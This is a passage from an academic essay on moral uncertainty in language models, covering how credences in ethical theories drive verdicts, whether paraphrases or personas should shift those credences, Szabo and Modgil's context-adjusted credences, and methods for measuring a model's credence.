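Shifts in credence can only flip a verdict when theories disagree. Suppose that every theory rates option *a* above option *b*, and that the model uses one set of credences for both. Then

EC(*a*) − EC(*b*) = Σ C(T) × [CW_T(*a*) − CW_T(*b*)]

Every bracket is positive. The credences sum to 1 and none is negative, so at least one is above 0. The total is therefore positive whatever the credences are, and *a* beats *b*. The lead is a weighted average of the gaps, so it can't be smaller than the smallest gap.

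Suppose the model is considering a lie that would cheat the dying patient out of an inheritance. If the lie is 5 units worse than telling the truth under utilitarianism, 7 under virtue ethics and 8 under deontology, then telling the truth comes out 5 to 8 units better whatever credences the model gives the three theories. Even a persona that turned the model from a convinced utilitarian into a convinced deontologist would only widen the margin from 5 to 8 units, without changing the verdict.

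Verdicts are nearly as stable under a slightly weaker kind of agreement, where some theories favour *a* and all the others rate the two options equally. MacAskill and colleagues defend a principle they call Dominance, under which *a* is more appropriate than *b* in such cases. Averaging satisfies Dominance, and *a* stays ahead as long as the model has some credence in a theory that favours it. The simplest form of My Favourite Theory violates Dominance. If a theory with 60% credence permits both options and one with 40% forbids *b*, that rule treats them as equally appropriate, although only *b* might be wrong.

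The proof assumes that the ratings stay fixed, and it fails if the model uses different credences for different options, as Szabo and Modgil showed with their robot. It also guarantees only that *b* will not beat *a*, so the overall winner can still change if there is a third option on which the theories disagree.

Unanimous cases can also mislead a tester. If every theory agrees on 80 out of 100 test questions, a shift in credence can change at most 20 verdicts, so a model could look 80% consistent while its credences swung from one extreme to the other.

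### Two numbers behind a hundred verdicts

A model with credences in three ethical theories can set only two of them independently, because the three must sum to one. If it uses them to answer a hundred yes-or-no moral questions, and its ratings and decision rule stay fixed, its answers can change only if those two credences change.

We can plot the two numbers as a point on a graph. For each question, the credences at which the two answers tie form a straight line, with "yes" winning on one side and "no" on the other. When the credences change, the point moves, and the verdicts that flip are those whose lines lie between the old point and the new one. A hundred lines can divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions (1 + 100 + 4,950), so the hundred verdicts can form at most 5,051 patterns. If the model judged each question directly, with nothing connecting the answers, there could be 2^100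 patterns, or about 10^30.

With two theories, the flips are correlated, because a fall in the credence in utilitarianism can only turn verdicts away from the options that utilitarianism favours. If a paraphrase flips some verdicts towards those options and others away from them, the ratings, the list of options or the decision rule must also have changed. With three theories, a verdict can flip even when the credence in utilitarianism stays the same. In the deathbed case with virtue ethics included, the lie scored −0.2 with credences of 0.52 in utilitarianism, 0.28 in deontology and 0.2 in virtue ethics. Moving 0.1 from deontology to virtue ethics raises the score to 2.08 − 1.08 − 0.9 = +0.1 and flips the verdict.

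This makes instability easier to detect, because a tester can watch two numbers instead of a hundred answers, provided the verdicts come from those numbers.

Reasoning from credences also gives each shift a wider reach. A model that judges cases directly might switch its verdict on comforting lies after a rewording and still judge organ allocation as before. A model that reasons from credences applies the shifted credences to every disputed question it answers later in that conversation, including questions on subjects unrelated to the reworded message. Relocation could therefore leave a model with fewer but larger inconsistencies. That is probably an improvement for someone auditing the model, but perhaps not for a user whose wording happens to shift the credences.

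### What instability can cost

Suppose the model is planning the bedside conversation in advance, and the current plan is to tell the truth. Each change of plan takes up some of a nurse's time, which is a loss of 0.4 units under both theories. At a credence of 0.65 in utilitarianism, lying is worth 0.5 more than telling the truth, so the model changes the plan. Then someone rewords the request and the credence falls to 0.55. Telling the truth is now worth 0.5 more than lying, so the model changes the plan back. It ends with its original plan, and the result is 0.8 units worse under both theories than if it had never changed the plan.

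In a case like this, the most the model would give up over a full cycle is the sum of the two theories' gaps multiplied by the shift, which here is 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit. This maximum is the same wherever the threshold lies, as long as the credence crosses it. If the credence doesn't cross it, the model loses nothing. With gaps of 1 and 99, the model can also lose up to 1 unit from a shift of only 0.01. Anyone who knew which wordings raised or lowered the credence could repeat the cycle, and the model would lose 8 units over ten rounds of two swaps at 0.4 units each.

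Philosophers call this kind of exploitation a value pump. A model that gave direct verdicts but flipped between the lie and the truth could lose in the same way, so the pump doesn't show that credences are worse than direct verdicts. A moral parliament may be vulnerable even with steady credences. Newberry and Ord admit that, because its pairwise votes can form a cycle, a parliament that takes decisions one at a time can make a series of choices worse than another it could have made.

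An agent that follows the wrong rule can also lose when its credences change for good reasons. In a case from Gustafsson, an agent has equal credence in two theories and is about to learn of a new argument for one of them, without knowing which. The argument will raise its credence in that theory to, say, 0.6. The agent will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a partisan option, worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other. An agent following My Favourite Theory will choose the partisan option whichever theory the argument supports. But whichever theory is true, the argument has a 60% chance of supporting it, so on that theory the partisan plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, less than the safe plan's 4. Gustafsson shows that My Favourite Option and the rules that rescale theories over the available options fail in the same way. An agent that averages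 the theories' values in comparable units gets 3.4 for the partisan option and chooses the safe one.

Averaging gets this case right because the credences follow the evidence. It can go wrong when they drift for no reason, as the nurse's wasted time shows. An agent could guard against this by resolute choice, which means making a plan at the outset and keeping to it even when later credences favour something else. Gustafsson objects that the agent would have to ignore new moral evidence and would arbitrarily give one moment authority over later ones. The objection about evidence is serious when the agent has just read a good argument, but it doesn't apply when the credence fell because of a paraphrase, which provides no new evidence.

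## When is it reasonable for credences to change with context?

An ethical theory is normally a claim about every situation. If utilitarianism is true, it is true in a hospital and in a courtroom, and it stays true when a user writes "fib" instead of "lie". On this view, a credence in utilitarianism should change only in response to evidence or argument about whether the theory is true, so a paraphrase can't justify a change.

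Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, shows how strong that evidence has to be. With two theories, the new odds on utilitarianism are the old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new information if utilitarianism is true divided by its probability if deontology is true. To justify lowering the credence in utilitarianism from 0.65 to 0.55, the information would have to be about one and a half times as probable under deontology as under utilitarianism. A paraphrase is equally probable under both, so its ratio is 1 and the credence should stay at 0.65. The formula applies even if ethical theories are necessarily true or necessarily false, just as a calculator's answer is evidence about an unknown digit of π.

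### Which changes carry evidence?

Rewording a question is the clearest example of a change in context that adds no evidence, and reordering the options is another. Assigning a persona adds none either, however strongly personas may sway models in practice. Telling a model to speak as a hospice chaplain may properly change what it says in character, but the instruction is not an argument for the chaplain's ethics, just as playing a Kantian gives an actor no new reason to believe Kant.

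An instruction can also change whose credences the model should use. If a hospital tells the model to weigh the theories as its patients did in a survey, the credences it uses may change without error, because they now describe the patients' views.

New arguments, counterexamples and expert testimony can all be evidence. A well-known counterexample to utilitarianism is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor and transplanting the organs. Someone who meets this case for the first time and can't accept the killing has a reason to lower their credence in utilitarianism. A language model has probably read about the surgeon many times in training. If its credence already reflects the case, that credence should not change when a user brings the case up. If the model had never worked through the case properly, the reminder may help it correct a mistake. Two conversations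 can therefore reasonably end with different credences only if one contains evidence that the model had not taken into account.

An expert's testimony is evidence for a theory to the extent that the expert is more likely to accept the theory if it is true than if it is false. A model usually can't check whether a user who claims to be a professor of ethics really is one. Even a real professor's acceptance of deontology would be unsurprising whichever theory is true, because philosophers split almost evenly between the three main families of theory in the survey that Takeshita and colleagues cite.

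Other changes of context alter the facts of the case. For *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) asked 101 people to blame, support or stay neutral about actions in 300 short scenarios, which covered six kinds of action in 50 circumstances each. When a farmer shot a stranger who was walking towards his barn late at night, about 59% supported the farmer and 18% blamed him. If the stranger had been a lost child, most participants would presumably have judged differently, as would most utilitarians and deontologists. New facts like these should change how each theory rates the options, but they are no reason to think either theory more likely to be true.

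### Vivid descriptions, one-sided arguments and order

A vivid description can give a model new facts about a case and perhaps also a reason to change its credences. Suppose a user describes in detail how terrified a dying patient would be to hear the truth. If the model had underestimated that terror, it should raise utilitarianism's rating of the lie, perhaps from +4 to +7, and leave its credences alone. The description might also help a reader understand how bad suffering is, which could be a reason to give utilitarianism more credence. But someone else could describe just as vividly a patient who discovers on the last day that everyone has been lying. If the two descriptions would move the credence in opposite directions, the one the model happens to read is poor evidence about which theory is true. A model could guard against this by imagining the opposite description before it changes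 its credence.

One-sided selections of arguments are a difficult case because each argument may be good. In the chapter *Metaethical Implications*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) mention someone who swings between strong moral opinions depending on which newspaper she reads and which television programme she watches. They use her to distinguish certitude, which is how confident a person is, from robustness, which is how well that confidence withstands new information and reflection. Her confidence is always high but never very robust. Newspapers print arguments, so she may be responding to evidence each time, but she fails to allow for how the newspaper selected it.

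Suppose a user sends the model five independent arguments for deontology, each of which alone would justify dividing the odds on utilitarianism by 1.5. If the model updates fully on each argument, its credence in utilitarianism falls from 0.65 to about 0.20. But if the user was looking only for arguments for deontology, and could just as easily have found five equally good ones for utilitarianism, the model should have expected to receive such a list whichever theory was true. Its credence should then hardly move, unless the arguments are better than it had expected.

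The order of the arguments should not affect the final credence, because multiplying the same ratios in a different order gives the same product. Suppose one argument doubles the odds on utilitarianism and another divides them by three. If the favourable argument comes first, a credence of 0.65 rises to 0.79 and then falls to 0.55. If the unfavourable one comes first, it falls to 0.38 and then rises to 0.55. The model may reasonably give different verdicts halfway through, but not at the end. If the two arguments share a premise, whichever comes later should count for less, but the final credence should still be the same. The order can be informative, for example if a user always puts the strongest argument first, but not if a tester shuffles the arguments at random.

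### The case for adjusting credences to the situation

Szabo and Modgil want agents to adjust their credences because researchers usually measure public support for ethical theories with simplified dilemmas, such as trolley problems, which leave out conditions a robot would face in a real emergency.

Credences may reasonably change when an agent has limited time and computing power. It can often apply a rule quickly, whereas working out consequences means comparing a huge number of possible actions and predicting what other agents will do. Credences may also reasonably change when distant consequences are uncertain. People asked about trolley problems often object that they know nothing about the victims, who might be five escaped murderers on one track and a scientist close to a medical breakthrough on the other. Szabo and Modgil suggest that the less an agent knows about such consequences,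 the less credence it should give to consequentialist evaluations.

Novel situations, by contrast, give reason to trust rules less. A rule banning vehicles from a park was not written with ambulances in mind, and a robot that follows a rule against letting anyone injure a human might interrupt an emergency tracheostomy. Szabo and Modgil also discuss acts that are good but go beyond duty. Suppose a self-driving car can avoid three pedestrians in a tunnel only by hitting the wall and killing its passenger. Now suppose the tunnel is wide enough for the car to scrape along the wall instead, at the risk of injuring the passenger and one pedestrian. They think killing the passenger is then no longer required, and credence in the utilitarian recommendation should fall.

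Their firefighting robot is in a hospital in a country under military blockade, and it must choose between saving the insulin in the left room and the patient in the right. Its one deontological rule is to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger, which favours the right room. Its utilitarian calculation favours the left, because many diabetics will need the insulin if the blockade continues. But the robot made that forecast in a hurry, and a more thorough analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end fairly soon.

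The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Szabo and Modgil give each theory a score between 0 and 1 for how well it handles the robot's limits when used to judge each room. For the left room, utilitarianism scores 0.1 and deontology scores 1. Multiplying the credences by these scores gives 0.06 and 0.4, and dividing both by their total, 0.46, gives adjusted credences of about 0.13 and 0.87. Both theories score 1 for the right room, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. A more cautious method takes the smaller of the score and the starting credence, which gives 0.1 and 0.4 for the left room, or 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling.

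In this example, the left room scores 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, while the right room scores 0 and 3. With the cautious method, the left room averages 0.2 and the right room 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. But the robot would have saved the patient without any adjustment, because the starting credences give the left room 0.6 and the right room 1.2.

### Rejecting an option that every theory prefers

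The adjustment does determine the outcome in the earlier example, where the robot divides its credence between act utilitarianism and two-level utilitarianism. Szabo and Modgil suppose the robot now has even less computing power, so act utilitarianism scores 0.1 for both rooms. Two-level utilitarianism also scores 0.1 for the left room, where it has no rule to apply, so the robot has to calculate. It scores 1 for the right room because it includes a rule about saving lives.

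| | Starting credence | Left: adjusted credence | Left: rating | Right: adjusted credence | Right: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted average | | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot violates the weak Pareto principle by going right. Under this principle, if every theory ranks one option above another, the overall ranking must do so too.

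Szabo and Modgil prove that the violation follows from two general conditions. The first is that if one theory rates option *a* higher than some other theory rates option *b*, some assignment of credences, possibly different for each option, makes *a* win under the decision rule. The second is that context can turn any starting credences into any others. Maximising expected choiceworthiness meets the first condition, and both of their adjustment methods meet the second.

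The robot's case shows how the proof works. Two-level utilitarianism gives the right room a score of 3, and act utilitarianism gives the left room a score of 1. A context could put nearly all the credence in two-level utilitarianism when the robot judges the right room, and nearly all of it in act utilitarianism when it judges the left. The right room would then average close to 3 and the left close to 1, so the right room ranks higher whatever the starting credences were. The theorem shows that some contexts produce such reversals, not that most do.

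Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they don't regard it as a defect. Their example is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. Men were more likely than women to be admitted overall, even though, by their account, women had the higher admission rate in each department, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. In the robot's case, the theories correspond to departments and the rooms to men and women. Two-level utilitarianism gives high ratings (4 and 3), like a department with a high admission rate, and it has 87% of the weight for the right room but only 40% for the left.

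The comparison explains the arithmetic well but does little to justify the robot's choice. To find out whether Berkeley's departments treated women worse than men, one should compare men and women within each department, because the overall rates also reflect which departments people applied to. Likewise, the robot should compare the rooms within each theory, and the left room is better under both.

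The reversal also depends on where zero lies on each theory's scale. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's ratings, the left room gets 1 and the right room 0. The theory still prefers the left room by 1 unit, but the left room now averages 1 and the right room 0, so the robot goes left. With one set of credences for both rooms, a shift like this could never change the verdict, because it would change both averages by the same amount. Szabo and Modgil treat the ratings as measures of overall goodness, which may imply a meaningful zero, but their method then needs a way to set that zero for each theory.

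### Belief in a theory or trust in its calculations?

One reply to Szabo and Modgil is that a slow processor makes the robot's utilitarian calculations less trustworthy, but doesn't make utilitarianism less likely to be true. The robot's uncertainty is about the facts, and they themselves describe its implementation of utilitarianism as unreliable. The robot could keep its credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and change the rating instead. Suppose that, according to utilitarianism, saving the insulin is 1 unit better than saving the patient if the blockade lasts, and 1 unit worse if it ends soon. If the robot forecasts that the blockade will last, but thinks the forecast has a 60% chance of being right, the expected advantage of saving the insulin falls from 1 unit to 0.2 (0.6 − 0.4).

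This also makes better sense of the case where the theories agree. Suppose the possibility of an early end to the blockade lowers both theories' ratings of the left room by 2 units. Act utilitarianism then rates the left room −1 and the right room 0, while two-level utilitarianism rates them 2 and 3, so both now favour the right room. The robot may well be right to save the patient, but it doesn't have to overrule every theory to do so once the ratings reflect what it knows about its own forecast. Szabo and Modgil's adjustment doesn't capture the problem with the left room, because two scores of 0.1 cancel out when the credences are rescaled to sum to 1.

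The other examples can be handled similarly. A wider tunnel gives the car a new option to rate under each theory. Under two-level utilitarianism, an agent should already calculate when the theory's rules don't fit, so the ambulance case is no evidence against the theory. The tracheostomy case is a counterexample to a badly worded rule, so it is a reason to give that version of the rule less credence in all situations.

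Szabo and Modgil could reply that a robot in a burning building has no time to estimate how wrong its calculations might be, and that a rough discount is better than none. This is a reasonable engineering argument, and it fits their definition of credence, since a society might want a robot to rely less on a theory when the robot can't apply it well, whether or not the theory is true. But it gives a thinker no reason to lower their degree of belief in utilitarianism.

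A change in belief would not explain the violation either. The left room would win by 2.2 to 1.2 if the robot used the starting credences for both rooms, and by about 3.61 to 2.61 if it used the adjusted credences of 0.13 and 0.87 for both. No single set of credences can reverse a unanimous verdict, so the violation can occur only if the robot uses different credences for different options.

With ordinary uncertainty, it can be sensible for credences to change with the option being considered. Leaving a car unlocked saves effort whether or not someone steals it, but most people lock their cars because doing so makes theft less likely. Makins (2021) notes in *Attitudinal Ambivalence* that one option being better in every possible state of the world settles the choice only if the choice doesn't affect how probable those states are. But a robot that enters the right-hand room does not make two-level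 utilitarianism more likely to be true.

### Reasons whose weight varies from case to case

Some ethical views make the importance of a consideration depend on the case. Value pluralists think that several things matter morally in their own right. W. D. Ross, a pluralist, held that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, and must judge which is weightier when those duties conflict. On his view, breaking a promise always counts against an act, but a strong enough reason for the act can outweigh it.

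Jonathan Dancy goes further in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. His version of particularism is the view that moral thought doesn't depend on a supply of principles. It rests on holism about reasons, the idea that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. Illegality is usually a reason not to do something, but it may be a reason to do it if the point is to protest against an intrusive law. Reasons for ordinary beliefs work the same way. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that swaps red and blue, it is a reason to think it is blue.

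Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, replies that some reasons seem not to vary with context. For example, causing an animal to suffer seems always to count against an act. Dancy allows that there may be a few such reasons, but denies that morality depends on them.

A pluralist can give moral considerations different weights in different contexts without changing their credence in any ethical theory. Someone certain that Ross was right may treat honesty as decisive in a courtroom and as trivial when planning a surprise party, while their credence in Ross's theory remains 1. An observer who mistook those weights for credences in deontology would wrongly conclude that the person was inconsistent. A language model might make the same mistake about itself if it reported a high credence in deontology whenever a question was about promises.

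Particularism also makes consistency harder to test. Two similar cases may properly get different verdicts if some small difference between them matters, and someone defending a model could nearly always point to one. This defense doesn't work for a faithful paraphrase, because on Dancy's view reasons vary with the other features of the case, and the paraphrase leaves those features unchanged. The reason to tell the dying patient the truth may disappear if the patient has asked not to be told, but it shouldn't disappear because a relative has put the question more politely.

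### Two systems that weight theories by case

In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) describe each moral dilemma with three numbers that sum to 1, one each for consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology. Each case is therefore a point in a triangle, which they call a normative simplex, with a theory at each corner. They collected 450 cases, mostly from people's accounts of their own dilemmas in online forums, with some additions by a language model. Another model, DeepSeek V3, assigned the scores, after an expert found that it agreed with human annotators more closely than the alternatives.

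Aijaz and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict which of 15 more specific theories, such as rule utilitarianism or Confucian virtue ethics, best fitted each case. The classifier was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 85.6% without the three scores and related measures, so the scores seem to contain some useful information. But they measure how well a theory fits the reasoning in a story. A deontology score of 0.8 for a story about a broken promise means the story is largely about duty, not that deontology has an 80% chance of being true.

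Because these scores sum to 1, they could easily be mistaken for credences. If they were used that way, deontology would have the most influence over stories told in terms of duties, and utilitarianism over stories that dwell on outcomes, so a narrator could change the verdict by choosing different words. The classifier's probabilities for the 15 specific theories aren't credences either, because Aijaz and colleagues used a mathematical setting to make them more concentrated, and nobody could become more certain about ethics that way. The setting cut the probabilities' entropy, a measure of how spread out they are, from 1.66 to 0.61.

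Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, have a language model choose what to consider instead of scoring theories. Their list contains 37 "grounds", including deontology, utilitarianism, care ethics and the probabilistic approach to moral uncertainty that MacAskill and his co-authors defend. For each dilemma, the model selects the grounds that seem relevant and reasons from them in the user's language. It gives the grounds no weights beyond selecting them or not. Lee and colleagues cite Dancy to support choosing afresh each time, and they want the choice to suit the user's culture. In one illustration, the model picks first-principles reasoning for the English version of a dilemma and contractarianism, which bases morality on agreement, for the Korean version.

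The language of a question may be a good guide to which reasons a user will recognise, but it is not evidence that contractarianism is true. Similarly, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues built tests whether a model can predict what a character with described values would think, not whether it can identify moral truths. In English, the most helpful ground was the probabilistic approach to moral uncertainty, which raised the model's score by 9.6 points when included. In Korean and Chinese, the grounds concerned with moral uncertainty lowered scores as a group. Because these results measure predictions of a character's judgement, they give no reason to be more uncertain about ethics in English than in Korean.

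Some of the variation in the model's choices has nothing to do with culture or the dilemma. Lee and colleagues measured agreement between selections with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.468 when the same model chose again with a different random seed, and 0.259 between different models. They reasonably conclude that the selections aren't random, and the chosen grounds also led to better answers than randomly chosen ones. But the same model still disagreed with itself a lot when neither the dilemma nor the language had changed. A difference between the English and Korean selections is evidence of cultural adaptation only if it exceeds the difference between two English runs.

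Selecting a ground doesn't guarantee that the model uses it, either. In a dilemma about a fire chief who let firefighters take felled timber, one small model selected ten grounds but explicitly mentioned two. In 20 English examples, that model used 52% of the grounds it had selected, and further training raised the share to 61%.

### If moral judgements are not beliefs

The distinction between evidence-free and evidence-bearing changes assumes that a moral judgement is a belief. Non-cognitivists hold that it is closer to a desire, so to judge that lying is wrong is to be against lying. Michael Smith argued in 2002 that this view can't account for moral doubt. A person can be very confident that something matters a little, or slightly confident that it matters enormously. A belief can represent both confidence and importance, but a desire seems to vary only in strength at any one moment.

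Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, replies that moral confidence could be confidence about what an improved version of oneself would want, such as a cleverer and fully informed one. Importance would be how strongly that self would want it. Lenman is quite sure that his improved self would like him to give up smoking, but has no idea whether it thinks he should get married. On this account, confidence should still depend on evidence, and a paraphrase provides no evidence about what a better-informed self would want. MacAskill and colleagues object that this covers only uncertainty about a matter of fact, because a person could know exactly what their improved self would approve of and still wonder whether it was right.

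Makins accounts for moral doubt without using beliefs. On his view, it can be ambivalence, which is greater when conflicting desires are stronger and more evenly matched. His example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn during the Second World War between joining the Free French Forces and staying with his mother. The student may have known exactly what he wanted, which was to do both. Credences describe this state badly, because someone with two overwhelming desires and someone with two faint ones would both have credences of 0.5 and 0.5, although the first is much more ambivalent.

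If Makins is right, it is less clear that a vivid description can lead someone into error. Beddor, in *Noncognitivism and Epistemic Evaluations*, points out that people can assess beliefs, but not desires, by the standards of evidence and knowledge. He presents this as a problem for non-cognitivists and proposes solving it by rethinking how desire and belief are related. Without some such solution, a passage that strengthens a reader's wish to spare the patient distress has changed what the reader wants, and the reader may not have misjudged any evidence.

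We would still have practical reasons to want a model's attitudes to stay the same when a question is paraphrased. Otherwise, two families in the same situation could get opposite advice because they worded their questions differently. A model that kept revising its plans would also waste the nurse's time, whether its beliefs or its desires were changing.

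## What counts as a language model's credence in an ethical theory?

To test whether a model's credences change with the prompt, a researcher must first decide what to measure. To get a model's credence in utilitarianism, the researcher can ask for a number, ask repeatedly which theory is true and count the answers, read the probabilities the model assigns to words such as "yes" and "no", or infer a credence from the model's verdicts. Each method gives a number between 0 and 1, but the four numbers may differ widely for the same model.

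### Asking, counting and reading probabilities

A stated credence is the easiest kind to obtain. A researcher asks "How likely is utilitarianism to be true?" and the model answers "65%". The model also uses this number if it calculates expected choiceworthiness during a conversation. But a model usually picks each word or part of a word by weighted random choice, so it could have given a different number. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, conclude that a single report can't directly reveal a credence. Averaging a hundred reports would remove most of the noise, but the model may still have learned only what a thoughtful person's answer to such a question sounds like.

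*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) came close to asking for credences. It asked models to place themselves among listed ethical outlooks, sometimes by assigning percentages. An answer of "40% deontological" may only mean that duties make up 40% of what the model considers, not that it gives deontology a 40% chance of being true. The paper sensibly treats each answer as part of a pattern of responses rather than a permanent belief.

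Counting answers has a different weakness, because the count depends on settings the user controls. Lowering the temperature, for example, makes likely answers even more likely, while raising it evens out the chances. If a model picks utilitarianism 65% of the time and deontology 35% at a temperature of 1, it will pick utilitarianism about 78% of the time at 0.5 and 58% at 2. Another common setting restricts sampling to the most likely tokens, which can raise the figure to 100%. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, which is typical in training, and sampling from all tokens. They add that nobody has explained why the resulting frequencies should match credences. There is also reason to expect a mismatch, since a model with a steady credence of 0.65 in utilitarianism should name utilitarianism every time it is asked which theory is most likely to be true.

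Reading the token probabilities directly avoids the lottery. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose asking "Is it the case that *p*?" and defining the model's credence as

credence in *p* = A / (A + D)

where A is the total probability of every way of assenting, such as "yes" or "sure", and D is the total for every way of dissenting. If A is 0.39 and D is 0.21, the credence is 0.65, and the remaining 0.40 goes to replies that don't answer the question.

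Keeling and Street reject such formulas. Replies such as "probably" and "unsure" also express an attitude to the claim, and it is unclear how to combine a 70% chance of "yes" with a 12% chance of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out such replies. They think "I am quite sure that *p*" both asserts *p* and comments on the speaker's confidence. In their view, a rational speaker's comment should match the credence, so the comment shouldn't help to define the credence. This argument works for "I am quite sure" but less well for "perhaps", which doesn't assert anything.

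With ethical theories, the omission could matter a great deal. A chatbot asked whether utilitarianism is true will probably start by explaining that philosophers disagree. If the probability of assent is 0.02 and that of dissent is 0.01, the formula gives a credence of 0.67 based on replies with a combined probability of only 3%. Keeling and Street also object that two questions with the same meaning can produce different token probabilities, so it is arbitrary to use only one of them.

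### Giving models the philosophers' survey

The 2020 PhilPapers survey recorded the positions of 1,785 philosophers on 100 questions, including whether they favour deontology, consequentialism or virtue ethics. The online post *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* reports how five models answered the prompt "How would you answer these philosophical questions if you had opinions on them?" GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose virtue ethics, DeepSeek-R1 chose deontology, Grok-2 chose consequentialism, and Gemini 1.5 combined consequentialism with deontology.

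A model that chooses a theory might have a credence of 0.4 in it, or 0.95. The post also gives only one set of answers per model, which doesn't show how often a model would choose the same theory again. The words "if you had opinions" may encourage a model to make some up. The chosen theories were also a poor guide to the models' verdicts. All five models would divert a runaway trolley to save more people, which many deontologists would accept. But GPT-4o, which chose virtue ethics, would also push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley, on the grounds that this minimises harm.

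According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views Do AIs Take*, the philosopher David Freeborn gave the same survey to a range of models and found that most of them often agree with each other, even on questions that divide philosophers. This agreement may only reflect similar training.

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, instead had models imitate 277 real philosophers, using details such as their specialism and doctoral institution. On a typical question, the real philosophers' answers had 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the imitations, partly because the models gave specialists in the same field overly similar answers. The study measures how well a model simulates other people, not how it would answer for itself. But it is evidence against having a model imagine a hundred philosophers and using their votes as its credences,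 because the imagined philosophers would probably disagree too little.

### Averaging over wordings

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models short scenarios with two possible actions each, instead of asking about theories. They did this because surveys on abstract rules assume that the respondent is an agent, and researchers disagree about whether models are agents. In 687 of the scenarios, one action was clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian. The other 680 had no clearly better action. In one of these, a terminally ill mother asks for help to end her life.

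Their basic measure is the action likelihood, the total probability of all replies that amount to choosing a given action. They estimated it by sampling replies and counting, because several companies did not release token probabilities. They put each scenario in six forms, using three templates with the actions in both orders. The templates asked the model to answer A or B, to repeat its preferred action, or to say yes or no to whether it preferred one action over the other. They call the average action likelihood over the six forms the marginal action likelihood.

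An average of 0.5 can come from a model that is undecided or from one whose choice changes with the wording of the question. Scherrer and colleagues use entropy to tell these apart. For a choice between two actions, entropy is 0 bits if the model always makes the same choice and 1 bit if it is equally likely to choose either.

| Chance of choosing the lie | Average | Total entropy | Entropy within each form | Entropy due to wording |
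|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in all six forms | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 in three forms, 0 in the other three | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Their consistency score is 1 minus the part due to wording, so the undecided model scores 1 and the easily swayed one scores 0. Shi and Scherrer (2024) point out in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* that a model that always picks the first option would also combine high certainty with low consistency.

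Most of the models, which date from the spring of 2023 or earlier, chose the common-sense action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Some were uncertain even in clear cases, partly because their answers depended on the form of the question. A few large commercial models had firm preferences in ambiguous cases and tended to agree with each other.

Later researchers have kept using entropy but haven't always compared wordings. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, tested 32 open models on dilemmas about self-driving cars. They began each answer with the word "Case", so that the next token would almost always be "1" or "2", and read off the two probabilities. They also divided entropy into two parts, uncertainty within a scenario and differences between scenarios, but neither part measures how much the wording matters. Confidence varied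 more between models than between kinds of dilemma.

Shi and Scherrer acknowledge that their survey used only English and isolated questions, while people mostly use models in longer conversations. Averaging over wordings also requires someone to choose which wordings to include and how to weight them. Keeling and Street allow that such averaging might help to measure a credence, but want an independent reason to think that the average reflects one. An average is also the wrong measure of context-dependence, because each user sees the answer to only one wording.

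An action likelihood isn't a credence in a theory. If a model has a steady credence of 0.65 in utilitarianism and maximises expected choiceworthiness, it should recommend the comforting lie every time, so its action likelihood for recommending it would be 1.

### Why verdicts alone can't fix credences

A model's implied credence in an ethical theory is the credence that would best explain its verdicts if it were following a given decision rule. Suppose a model maximises expected choiceworthiness, and a researcher knows how strongly utilitarianism and deontology favour each option. In one case, the rule favours lying only if the model's credence in utilitarianism is above 0.6, and in another only if it is above 0.75. If the model recommends lying in the first case and telling the truth in the second, its implied credence in utilitarianism must be between 0.6 and 0.75. More cases would narrow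 the range.

The researcher doesn't know what ratings the model is using, so different credences could explain the same behaviour. In the deathbed case, utilitarianism favours the lie by 4 units. If deontology favours the truth by 6 units, a model with a credence of 0.4 in deontology and 0.6 in utilitarianism is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, because 0.6 × 4 = 0.4 × 6. If deontology favours the truth by only 4 units, a model with a credence of 0.5 in each theory is also indifferent.

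Collecting more verdicts doesn't solve this. With *u* again for the credence in utilitarianism, and *g* and *h* for the two theories' gaps, utilitarianism's option wins when

*u* / (1 − *u*) > *h* / *g*

Multiplying the odds on the left and every deontological gap by the same number leaves every verdict unchanged. For example, a model with a credence of 0.65 in utilitarianism and deontological gaps of 6 and 12 in two cases will give the same verdicts as one with a credence of about 0.55 and gaps of 4 and 8. The verdicts would still match over a thousand cases if every gap were scaled the same way. This is the problem of comparing units again, and fixing a common scale for the two theories independently would remove the ambiguity.

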